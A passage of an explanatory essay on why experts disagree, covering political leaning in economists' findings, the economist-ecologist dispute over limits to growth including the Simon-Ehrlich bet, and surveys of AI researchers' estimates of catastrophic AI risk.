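The researchers also picked out statements where views about inequality or market failure might affect the answer, and labeled one answer to each as market-friendly. How often panelists gave that answer varied no more from person to person than it would have by chance (p = 0.70). If the panel had camps, some members would have consistently given the market-friendly answer and others would have consistently rejected it.

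Jelveh and colleagues did find, in the same answers, that economists on the right gave the market-friendly answer more often. They knew the politics of 20 panelists from campaign contributions and petitions, and estimated that of others from their academic writing. In the simplest regression, a known conservative's odds of giving the market-friendly answer were about 1.7 times a known liberal's. For example, if a liberal gave it 60% of the time, a conservative would give it about 72% of the time.

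The two results are compatible. Gordon and Dahl tested for any kind of difference between panelists, and such a broad test can miss a modest political difference. Using information about each person's politics makes the test more sensitive, but 20 people is a small sample, and the size of the estimate changes a lot with the statistical controls. The panelists' answers probably differ slightly with their politics without splitting the panel into two sides.

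Party may not be the only influence on economists' views. Jelveh and colleagues cite Luigi Zingales's finding that panelists on company boards were more likely to reject the statement that chief executives earn more than they contribute.

### Facts and values in a wider survey

A survey of American Economic Association members covers a much broader group. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021), in *Consensus among economists 2020*, compared its results over four decades and found that agreement had grown on many propositions, especially those about income distribution and fiscal policy (the use of government spending and taxes to steer the economy). Economists now largely support policies to reduce income inequality, and most are concerned about climate change.

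*Progress in economics*, a summary by one of the participants, reports that the 2020 survey covered 46 topics and lists trade barriers among those with strong consensus. *Consensus among Economists 2020*, Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez's poster about the survey, gives the proposition that tariffs and import quotas "usually reduce general economic welfare". However, "consensus" here allows for a lot of dissent, since one measure in the survey's online appendix, *Alternative consensus measures*, requires only that two-thirds of respondents give the same general answer.

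The proposition about tariffs is mostly a factual claim. Support for reducing inequality also depends on how much a person values equality, so growing agreement could mean that the evidence has persuaded economists, their values have changed, or people with different values have joined the profession.

According to Jelveh and colleagues, Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba surveyed labor and public finance economists at 40 leading universities in the 1990s, and found that the economists' policy positions were strongly related to their values. The survey asked about facts, policies and values separately. The relationship is not a sign of bias, because two economists can agree on how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate and disagree about whether the higher pay is worth the lost jobs. There is more reason to suspect bias if an economist's politics also predicts their estimate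 of the job losses.

### Politics in the language of papers

Few economists state their politics in their research, so Jelveh and colleagues looked for signs of political leaning in the words economists used. They began with those who had donated to political campaigns or signed petitions on economic policy. Donations and petitions matched for 237 of the 238 who had done both, with 164 on the left and 73 on the right. The other had donated equally to each side.

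This gave the researchers both the politics and the papers of 2,471 economists. They used a machine-learning program to find which phrases in about 80,000 articles and working papers were associated with each political side, and then to predict other economists' politics from their writing.

The phrases are technical terms rather than slogans. "Child care" and "minimum wage" were signs of left-wing politics, and "rent seeking" and "stock return" were signs of right-wing politics. Since phrases like these mostly show what an economist works on, the program also compared papers on the same topic. The political association of a phrase could then vary by topic. For example, "transaction cost" was a sign of right-wing politics in papers on labor discrimination and of left-wing politics in papers on macroeconomic policy.

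The researchers tested the program on economists it had not been trained on. Given one economist from the left and one from the right, it correctly identified which was which about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Economists' academic writing therefore contains some information about their politics, but the program would often misjudge individual economists.

Predicted politics varied by field. Economists in finance, macroeconomics and industrial organization (the study of how firms compete) leaned further right than average, and labor economists leaned further left. Business school faculty also leaned right. Economists may choose fields that suit their politics or adopt their colleagues' politics. Either way, a paper's reviewers are likely to share its author's leanings, which could make peer review worse at catching political bias.

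### Politics and published estimates

Jelveh and colleagues then collected 237 estimates of quantities that matter for policy, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment and the effect of unions on productivity. They used the survey by Fuchs and colleagues to decide whether higher or lower values favored conservative policies. Authors whom the program placed further right tended to report more conservative results. The gap between the most left-leaning and most right-leaning authors in the sample was about a quarter of the full ranking of results on a topic.

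The researchers illustrate what this could mean with the top rate of income tax. In a standard formula, the best rate is:

top tax rate = 1 / (1 + 1.5 × *e*)

Here *e* measures how strongly the incomes that top earners report respond to taxes. When those incomes respond more, a high tax rate raises less money, so the best rate is lower. The average estimate of 0.31 gives a best rate of 68%. Jelveh and colleagues calculate that the most left-leaning researchers on this subject would be expected to find a value of about 0.20, which gives a rate of 77%, and the most right-leaning about 0.44, which gives 60%. That calculation uses a somewhat larger effect of politics than the paper's main results for the same measure. Using the main results would give rates of about 74% and 62%.

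These differences would matter to a government, but politics explained at most about 4% of the variation between published estimates of the same quantity.

Some checks support the finding. Predicted politics had no relation to estimates with no clear political meaning, such as the value of a recreational area. The pattern also held when the program used only the first half of each economist's papers, so economists changing their politics in response to their results probably isn't the main cause. Other checks give weaker support. The researchers ran the analysis in 324 ways, and the relation was in the expected direction in 93% of them but statistically significant in only 29%. Among the 46 estimates by economists whose politics they knew directly, the relation was positive but not significant.

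Jelveh and colleagues tentatively conclude that economists' political preferences influence their findings, perhaps without their noticing, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. Economists on each side may prefer different methods for reasons unrelated to the answer they hope for, and readers can't tell from published papers what their authors tried first.

### Changing the name on a statement

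In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. Without telling participants, the researchers randomly varied the name shown with each statement, which shouldn't affect whether the statement is true. Economists agreed less when a statement was attributed to someone outside the mainstream of the profession than when the same statement was attributed to a mainstream economist.

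Most participants would presumably disapprove of this. Tax Research UK's *The economic mainstream is biased* (2019) quotes the researchers' summary, in which 82% of participants said people should judge a statement only by its content.

A name can be legitimate evidence, however, because some economists have better records than others. Javdani and Chang rejected this as an explanation for their results, partly because changing or removing the name affected specialists in the relevant area about as much as other economists. Specialists should need the name less because they can assess the claim themselves. Changing or removing the name also didn't affect how confident economists were in their answers, although losing a useful clue should have made them less sure.

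The researchers also note that the effect of the names differed greatly with economists' politics. This is weaker evidence of bias, because rational economists would diverge in the same way if those with different politics trust different people. A name can also change what a statement seems to mean. A remark about the failings of markets might sound like a call for modest regulation if one economist made it, and like a call for public ownership if another did.

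Specialists were affected as much as others. This suggests that expertise in a subject doesn't stop economists from relying on a name, but not that it makes them rely on it more.

### From a researcher's views to a result

Another way to look for bias is to give many researchers the same data and see whether their results match their politics. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke did this with 158 researchers in 71 teams. Every team used the same international surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Beforehand, the researchers said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

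About 55% of the participants were sociologists and 27% were political scientists, so the study is better evidence about social scientists in general than about economists.

Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then designed its own analysis. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive but clustered around zero. The original study of the teams concluded that researchers' characteristics, including their views on immigration, did not explain the differences.

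Borjas suspected that this conclusion depended on the original study's analysis, which compared teams with different views after adjusting for the methods they used. If views affect results through the choice of method, that adjustment removes the effect the study was looking for. Similarly, a study of whether coffee keeps people awake would find no effect if it adjusted for caffeine.

The reanalysis left out the adjustment for method. The table shows the percentage of each group's estimates that were clearly positive (immigration increases support for social programs) or clearly negative, before any other adjustment.

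| Teams | Clearly positive | Clearly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Anti-immigration | 3.7 | 11.9 |

The two groups' average estimates were close, at 0.014 and −0.019. After adjustment for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size, the gap grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031), the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the adjusted estimates.

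Borjas and Breznau traced much of this gap to five choices:

- whether to combine questions about different social programs into one score
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or by the number arriving
- whether to use a statistical model that treats people surveyed in the same country and year as a group
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the survey from 2016

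The five choices had little effect individually but mattered in combination. The teams used 58 combinations, and the researchers calculated the average result of each. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the most negative averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the most positive. By this calculation, the five choices accounted for 68% of the adjusted gap.

That percentage is probably too high. When only anti-immigration teams used a combination, its average came entirely from their estimates. The percentage therefore includes the effect of anything else those teams did that made their results more negative, not just the five choices.

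Other participants also scored each team's design without seeing its results. The average score was 0.35 standard deviations for moderate teams, 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. This may mean that teams with strong views chose worse methods. Borjas and Breznau point out that reviewers may also have favored conventional designs, which tended to confirm the earlier finding of no effect, and that an unconventional design is sometimes better.

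### The dispute over the reanalysis

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but argue that the main result depends on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the claim of bias. When they restored those estimates, the relation between views and results was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they calculated and weighted the estimates as the original study had.

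A blog post about the dispute, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains how the exclusion happened. The regression compares teams that have the same mix of disciplines. Each of the four teams was the only one with its mix, so it could not affect the result. The post also notes that the relation appears only after adjustment for discipline, and that Borjas and Breznau had not explained why the relation would not appear without that adjustment.

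Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). They call the claim of a coding error false and say the criticism requires no correction. In their original paper, they had defended the adjustment by arguing that discipline could influence both a researcher's politics and methods.

Each side supports its case by running the analysis in many ways. Borjas and Breznau tried 883 versions and found a relation significant at the lenient 10% level in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 and found a significant positive relation in only three, all close to the version they were criticizing. These totals are weak evidence by themselves, because each side decided which versions were reasonable enough to include.

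The result is fragile, whether or not "error" is the right word, because it disappears when four of the 71 teams are included again. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and the researchers could not assign views at random. The study shows a plausible way for politics to influence results, but it is weak evidence that politics did so here.

It is also unclear which result each side would have wanted. A reader commented under the blog post that some libertarians favor immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for social programs. Such a libertarian might have welcomed a negative estimate, which counts as the anti-immigration result in the study.

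### Bias or a legitimate choice of method

Even a solid link between researchers' views and their methods would not prove bias, because two teams that chose different measures may have answered different questions correctly. For example, one team might use the number of immigrants living in a country and another the number arriving each year. People might react to rapid change but not to a large, settled immigrant population.

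In an earlier project, many teams analyzed the same data and reached widely varying results. Auspurg and Bruderl (2021) argue in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* that the results varied mainly because the research question was unclear and teams interpreted it differently. Once the question was precise, the results fell within a narrow range.

A choice of method looks more like bias if the researcher made it because of the answer it gave. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may explore the data until they find a result that makes a good story. They could do this without being dishonest. Numerate partisans may behave similarly, rechecking a calculation only when they dislike its answer. But the experiment recorded only the analyses that teams submitted, so it can't show whether anyone worked this way.

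Some experiments on peer review keep a study's method the same and change only its conclusion. Borjas and Breznau describe one in which psychologists read a study of student activists who had occupied a campus building. Left-leaning psychologists rated the paper more highly when it found that the activists had greater well-being than other students. In a Norwegian experiment, researchers thought a study of relations between majority and minority groups was better designed when its conclusion suited the liberal left. A reviewer can reasonably be more skeptical of a surprising conclusion, but that is a poor reason to rate an identical design lower.

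Economists could reduce this kind of bias by committing to a method before they see the data. Jelveh and colleagues expect this to weaken the influence of politics on individual estimates, but they warn that economists might respond by moving into fields where colleagues share their politics. The choice of research question would then be as political as before.

### More expertise and more evidence

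None of these studies directly tests whether the gap between liberals and conservatives is wider among specialists in a subject than among other economists. The closest evidence is that panelists who shared a field agreed more, and that names swayed specialists about as much as others. Neither result suggests expertise increases political division, though the second suggests that expertise doesn't remove every bias.

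The role of evidence is less clear than the panel results suggest. Gordon and Dahl showed that economists disagree more where there is little research, but not that these disagreements are political. The panel split over the fracking statement, for example, but not along party lines. Jelveh and colleagues also found a political lean in estimates of the effects of minimum wages and taxes, which economists have studied for decades. If that lean is real, plentiful evidence can bring economists close together without fully removing the influence of politics.

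Poor feedback could explain why some of the political division among economists remains. Unlike a weather forecaster, an economist who estimates how many jobs a minimum wage eliminates never learns the true answer. Other economists can only produce more estimates, and they face the same choices of data and method.

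## Economists and ecologists on the limits of natural resources

Economists and ecologists have disagreed for about half a century over whether natural limits will end economic growth. Unlike economists with different politics, the two groups don't learn the same theory. Both professions include people who know a great deal about the subject, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the dispute.

### The ecologists' case

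A habitat's carrying capacity is the largest population it can support indefinitely. A population can exceed it for a while by using up the food or soil it depends on, but then it crashes. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that the human population was heading for such a crash. Donella Meadows and others used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), and concluded that growth would end within a hundred years if existing trends continued.

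Part of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose a stock would last *S* years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate *g* per year. Then:

years left = ln(1 + *g* × *S*) / *g*

A stock that would last 100 years at constant use lasts about 46 years if use grows by 3% a year. If the stock turns out to be five times as large, it still lasts only about 92 years.

Ecologists also worry about losses that prices don't reflect. Nobody owns the atmosphere or charges for pollination by wild bees, so people can damage both without paying, and they get no warning from rising prices. Some losses, such as extinctions, are permanent.

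Some environmental scientists don't think the limits are fixed. In *The Shifting Boundaries of Sustainability Science*, Matthews and Boltz (2012) respond to colleagues who derived limits to growth from physics and large-scale ecological patterns. They accept many of their colleagues' points but warn against an overly deterministic view, because ecosystems and economies both change.

### The economists' case

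Economists expect scarcity to lead people to find more of a resource, recycle it, or replace it. If copper runs short, its price rises, so mining companies dig poorer ores, scrap dealers collect more old wire, and manufacturers switch to aluminum or glass fiber. The economist Julian Simon argued that human inventiveness would keep overcoming shortages this way. The record for metals supports his argument. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) reports that the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, at similar inflation-adjusted prices.

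William Nordhaus added the idea of a "backstop technology", an expensive but practically unlimited source of energy. Its cost limits how high the price of scarce fuels can go. Nordhaus also criticized models like the one behind *The Limits to Growth* for leaving out prices and allowing too little technical progress. Robert Solow argued that people today owe later generations the ability to live as well as people do now, but not any particular mineral. In his view, people can fairly use up a mine if they leave behind enough machines, buildings and knowledge to make up for it.

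Economists who study the environment mostly accept the ecologists' point about missing prices. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Do Environmental and Natural Resource Economists Around the World Agree* (2026) gives early results from 193 of them in several world regions. More than 84% rejected the claim that unregulated markets provide the right amount of public goods (such as clean air, which everyone can use), and 86% said that protecting biodiversity was a concern. But 73% thought that taxes or tradable permits, which put a price on pollution, control it more efficiently than fixed standards.

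### How far machines can replace nature

The technical crux is how easily produced capital, such as machines and buildings, can replace natural capital, such as minerals, soil, forests and a stable climate. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high value means that it is easy to replace one with the other. A simple model that gives both equal weight is:

output = (0.5 × *K*^*r* + 0.5 × *N*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ

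*K* is produced capital and *N* is the natural input, and both start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *N*. The table shows how much produced capital an economy would need to keep output unchanged as the natural input shrinks.

| σ | Natural input falls by 20% | Natural input falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 times as much | 2.8 times as much |
| 1 | 1.25 times as much | 10 times as much |
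| 0.5 | 1.33 times as much | No amount is enough |

In the last case, output can never exceed a fifth of its original level, however many machines people build. Solow's bargain with later generations works if machines can easily replace natural resources. When substitution is hard, the ecologists are right that a large enough loss of nature limits the economy, unless technology changes how output depends on nature.

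The three cases are almost identical for a small loss. Experience of mild scarcity is therefore weak evidence about severe scarcity, and two people could agree on all the data so far but expect very different futures.

The data on substitutability are also poor. Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2019), in *Is natural capital really substitutable*, reviewed published estimates and found that most do not stand up to scrutiny. Their own evidence, on energy in industry and land in farming, suggests that substitutability may be low to moderate. They add that substitutability is even harder to estimate for unpriced or mispriced resources, which worry ecologists most.

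Researchers can estimate the value of ecosystem services by asking people what they would pay for them. *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital* combined more than 400 such studies and found that when income rises by 10%, people's willingness to pay for ecosystem services rises by about 8%. It estimates from this that the value of these services relative to other goods grows by about 2.2% a year, which would double it in 32 years. This supports the ecologists' view that nature is becoming relatively scarcer. But these studies measure what people would pay, and people may not know what an ecosystem does for them or how close it is to collapse.

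### The bet

In the *Social Science Quarterly* in 1980, Simon challenged pessimists to bet on whether raw materials would become more expensive, and let them choose the materials. Ehrlich accepted. According to Meadows, Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy. Simon would pay the difference if the $1,000 basket cost more in September 1990 than in September 1980, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay if it cost less. Simon took the greater risk, since a price can rise without limit but can't fall below zero.

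All five metals became cheaper. Using average prices for each year, Our World in Data finds that tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by about a fifth or a quarter, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly. Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07, which was a larger share of the original $1,000 than the basket had lost, because of inflation. HumanProgress' *Update on the five metals from the Simon-Ehrlich bet* puts the average fall at 36% after inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so 36% of the original $1,000 was worth roughly $570 in 1990 money.

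Simon was somewhat lucky. If the bet had ended in 1989, nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than at the start. Our World in Data also checked each metal in each decade since 1900 and found that each man would have won about half the time. HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*, which sides with Simon, describes an analysis by Kiel and others in which Ehrlich would have won 61% of 98 ten-year periods and 59% of 25-year periods. But the ten-year periods overlap and cover only about ten separate decades, so 61% is not clearly different from half.

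The record still seems to favor Simon's original claim that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. Our World in Data cites research that found no real trend in mineral prices since 1840. If the world were running out of these metals, prices should have climbed as production multiplied.

### What losing should have changed

Ehrlich was unmoved. Meadows quotes him as saying that "the bet doesn't mean anything" and comparing Simon to someone who jumps off the Empire State Building and says all is well while passing the tenth floor. He still expected metal prices to rise eventually, but was more worried about "the declining capacity of our planet to buffer itself" against human damage.

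How far Ehrlich should have changed his mind depends on how likely the result was under each view. Suppose someone is 80% sure that metals are becoming scarcer, but knows that prices fluctuate. They think the basket has a 40% chance of getting cheaper over a decade if they are right and a 60% chance if Simon is. Simon's win is then 1.5 times as likely under his view as under theirs, so their confidence should drop only to 73%. If they had instead given the basket a 20% chance of getting cheaper under their own view, Simon's win would be three times as likely under his, and their confidence should drop to 57%.

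Ehrlich chose the metals and accepted the terms, which suggests he had some confidence of winning, so it is hard to accept that the result meant nothing. That reply would have been more convincing if he had said in 1980 that a loss would prove little. Simon always admitted that he could lose, according to Econlib's *A longer-term Simon-Ehrlich bet*.

Even so, the bet was a poor test of the ecologists' main claim. Recessions and political events can move metal prices for a decade without any change in how much metal is left. Metals also have owners and world markets, so they are where the economists' mechanism should work best. The state of fisheries or the climate can't be inferred from the price of tin. Ehrlich's earlier predictions of widespread famine were closer to the claim about carrying capacity, and their failure counts against him more than the metal prices do. Our World in Data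 notes that the famines did not happen and that food supply per person has risen since the 1980s.

The Empire State Building comparison has a weakness too, because it lets no good news before the crash count as evidence. Some natural systems do behave this way. A fishing fleet, for example, can keep up its catch until the stock collapses, but then the two sides could measure the stock instead of the catch. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider tried something similar in 1995, when they offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and carbon dioxide in the air. Simon declined because he preferred to bet on measures of human welfare, so each side wanted to bet on the outcomes that mattered in its own theory.

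### How far apart the disciplines are

In 2015, Stefan Drews and Jeroen van den Bergh surveyed researchers about growth for *Scientists' views on economic growth versus the environment* (2017). They emailed researchers who had published on growth and the environment or in leading economics and environmental science journals, and 814 replied. *Public and Scientific Opinion on Climate Policy, Economic Growth and the Environment* (Drews, 2016) gives the results by field. The table shows the percentages who thought that growth in rich countries would end permanently within 25 years and that it never would.

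| Field | Respondents | Within 25 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth economists | 34 | 12 | 56 |
| Environmental economists | 228 | 9 | 50 |
| Other economists | 75 | 7 | 37 |
| Ecological economists | 131 | 26 | 20 |
| Environmental social scientists | 156 | 21 | 25 |
| Natural scientists | 159 | 30 | 20 |

Ecological economists, a separate school that has long criticized the pursuit of growth, answered much more like natural scientists than like other economists. The main division is therefore between mainstream economics and the other fields, though a fifth of the natural scientists expected growth to continue forever.

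The sample may exaggerate or understate these differences. Only 12% of those invited took part, and *Whither economics* (2017) reports a rate of 22% among authors from one environmental economics journal. Drews acknowledges that critics of growth may have been especially keen to reply, and trusts the comparisons between fields more than the overall averages.

The fields were closer on a more concrete question. Drews and van den Bergh asked whether the world economy could keep growing by 1.5% per person a year while emissions fell fast enough to limit warming to 2°C. Overall, 61% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and environmental economists gave the same median answer as natural scientists. But the question also included the information that emissions per unit of output had been falling much too slowly, which may have pushed everyone toward the same answer.

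On most statements about growth, researchers who had published more on growth and the environment answered like those who had published less, though they were slightly more likely to expect growth to end, with the odds rising by about 28% for every ten papers. Those who had published more on growth in general were sometimes more favorable to it. Researchers' views may be shaped by the literature they read, or they may write about what they already believe. Drews did not test whether the gap between disciplines, or between left and right, was wider among more experienced researchers, so the survey can't show whether polarization grows with knowledge.

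### What "green growth" means to those who answer

Later surveys asked about green growth, the idea that economies can keep growing while doing less environmental damage. In *Shades of green growth scepticism among climate policy researchers*, King, Savin and Drews (2023) used survey answers to class 764 researchers who had published on climate policy as supporters of green growth (27%), degrowth (28%) or "agrowth" (45%). Degrowth means deliberately shrinking production and consumption in rich countries, and agrowth is the view that governments should be neutral about growth. About 85% of social scientists outside economics were skeptical of green growth. Economists and engineers favored it most, and natural scientists were spread fairly evenly across the three groups.

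By contrast, Suter, Strahm and colleagues (2025) found in *Green growth beliefs* that 59% of the 3,028 academics they surveyed endorsed green growth. Differences in the samples and in the questions may each explain part of the gap. King and colleagues sorted people by whether they thought growth was essential for life satisfaction, whether it was necessary to pay for environmental protection, and whether rich countries might have to give it up so that poor ones could develop. They didn't ask whether green growth is possible, so someone who thinks it is feasible but does little for happiness in rich countries could count as a skeptic.

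Suter and colleagues asked whether growth can be clean, and the best predictor of a person's answer was whether they thought growth was crucial for human well-being. How much people need growth doesn't directly affect whether it can be clean, so this looks like wishful thinking, or its opposite among critics of growth. The link could also be innocent, since someone who learned economics from optimistic teachers would probably have absorbed both beliefs.

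### Why the disciplines stay apart

Political values play a part in the disagreement. In Drews's analysis, political orientation was related to answers on all 16 statements about growth, usually more strongly than any other characteristic. When asked why colleagues disagreed, 31% of respondents who gave a reason cited ideology, values or worldview, the most common type of answer. Economists with different politics also disagree with each other, though less than economists and ecologists do. But most differences between fields remained after adjustment for politics, so ecologists and economists would probably still disagree if they all had the same politics.

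King and colleagues also found that more than half of researchers from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held views supporting green growth, compared with about 14% of those from the European Union. Researchers from poorer countries may value growth more because their countries have more to gain from it.

Training seems to affect which problems researchers think about. In Down To Earth's *Economists and environmental scientists see the world differently*, Manuel Suter describes a survey that asked 2,365 researchers to list up to nine of the most relevant environmental issues. Economists were as likely as environmental scientists to name climate change, but less likely to name problems such as biodiversity loss and chemical pollution. Researchers who listed more kinds of problems had less faith in technology and more in regulation and degrowth, even after adjustment for field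 and politics. Economics journals also publish little about these problems. Rethinking Economics' *Economics Journals' engagement in the planetary emergency* found that in 94% of the top 300 economics journals, fewer than 1% of articles from 2000 to 2019 dealt with natural capital, ecosystem services or biodiversity.

As in other professions, selection could produce the same results, since students who love wildlife may choose ecology and those who admire markets may choose economics. None of these surveys tested this by following people through their training.

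Some of the dispute arises because people are answering different questions. "Are there limits to growth?" can mean whether metals will become expensive, whether ecosystems will collapse, whether GDP can rise while resource use falls, or whether rich countries should want more GDP. An economist who doubts that metals will become expensive and an ecologist who expects ecosystems to collapse may both be right. *Reimagining Growth Futures* (2025) compared supporters of green growth and degrowth on nine dimensions and found substantial disagreement within each camp and some agreement between them.

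When economists and ecologists answer the same factual question, such as how far technology can separate growth from resource use, their remaining disagreement is best described as rational divergence. Hickel and Kallis (2020), in *Is Green Growth Possible?*, found no evidence that the world can reduce its total resource use while its economy keeps growing. An ecologist can reasonably treat this as a strong sign that it won't happen. An economist can reasonably reply that governments have rarely made people pay for environmental damage, so past trends are weak evidence of what high prices would achieve. They agree on the evidence but start from different priors, the ecologist's based on populations that crashed and the economist's on shortages that people overcame.

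This defense doesn't cover disagreements about whether growth is desirable, because those are about values. It also doesn't cover someone who accepts a test and rejects it after losing, or who judges whether growth can be clean by how much they want it. Different priors should matter less as shared evidence accumulates, so the defense is weakest for metals, which have more than a century of price data, and strongest for severe losses of nature that no modern economy has yet experienced.

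## How AI researchers divide on catastrophic risk

Nobody has yet observed a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, so researchers estimating the risk have even less direct evidence than economists and ecologists arguing about natural limits. Their estimates cover almost the whole range of probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with his fellow computer scientist Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Surveys measure how common such views are, but provide much less evidence on whether researchers who know more disagree more.

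### How estimates vary with the sample

The largest survey to ask AI researchers for a probability of catastrophe dates from October 2023. The research group AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 to take part, and 2,778 (15%) did. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. On the version that most people received, the median was 5%, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

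AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which put the same question to 241 language models, still compared their answers with those from the 2023 survey.

The newer surveys selected people differently. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people by 2100. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees about extinction or permanent disempowerment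 before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly were leaders in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing serious harm, and in work on other existential risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question.

| Respondents | Selection | Median estimate |
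|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Recent authors at six AI venues | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Prominent people from several fields | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Attendees of a summit on existential risk | 25% |
| Harvard audience | People who chose to come to a public event | 40–60% |

The mean among the safety leaders was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The lowest estimate at the summit matched the median among AI researchers in 2023. People who consider the risk negligible are unlikely to work on AI safety or attend such a summit, so this gap doesn't show that studying AI safety makes people more worried. The surveys also asked about different outcomes, and AI advanced a great deal between the 2023 survey and the 2026 one.

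### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions in 2023 and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully.

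The assumption about future machines doesn't seem to explain the results. It applied to a question about the long-run effects of such machines, and respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. The questions about extinction did not include the assumption, yet their medians were also at least 5%.

Dietterich's doubt about the quality of the estimates is more serious. One version of the extinction question covered only catastrophes that happen because humans can't control AI. These can't be more likely than all AI catastrophes combined, but the median for this version was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader one. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which members of the public gave estimates of AI risk almost a million times apart, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of rare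 events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but a median of 5% is probably better evidence that they take the risk seriously than of how large they think it is.

People who fear AI may also have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts limited this bias by describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so an influx of people already worried about AI can't have produced the overall median.

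### Probabilities and priorities

In summer 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Instead of asking for probabilities, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of those who answered named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or job losses (7%). In the same survey, 87% said that AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

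The 3% figure depends partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted worries about controlling AI (4%), very advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately. Adding these would raise the total to at most about 10%.

These results are compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because someone who sees that chance of extinction decades from now could still worry most about fake videos in the next election. AI Impacts found a similar ranking when it asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. The spread of false information came first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

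The two teams criticize each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability hides researchers' uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. AI Impacts replies that the O'Donovan survey had a response rate of only 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that figure counts everyone who opened the survey, while the 4,260 people in their analysis were about 4% of those invited. Both samples may be unrepresentative of the field.

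### Two clusters of belief

Field's survey is the most direct attempt to find out why experts disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also funded the study.

Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The table shows the percentage of all participants who agreed and the average rating in each group.

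| Statement | All, % who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
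| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
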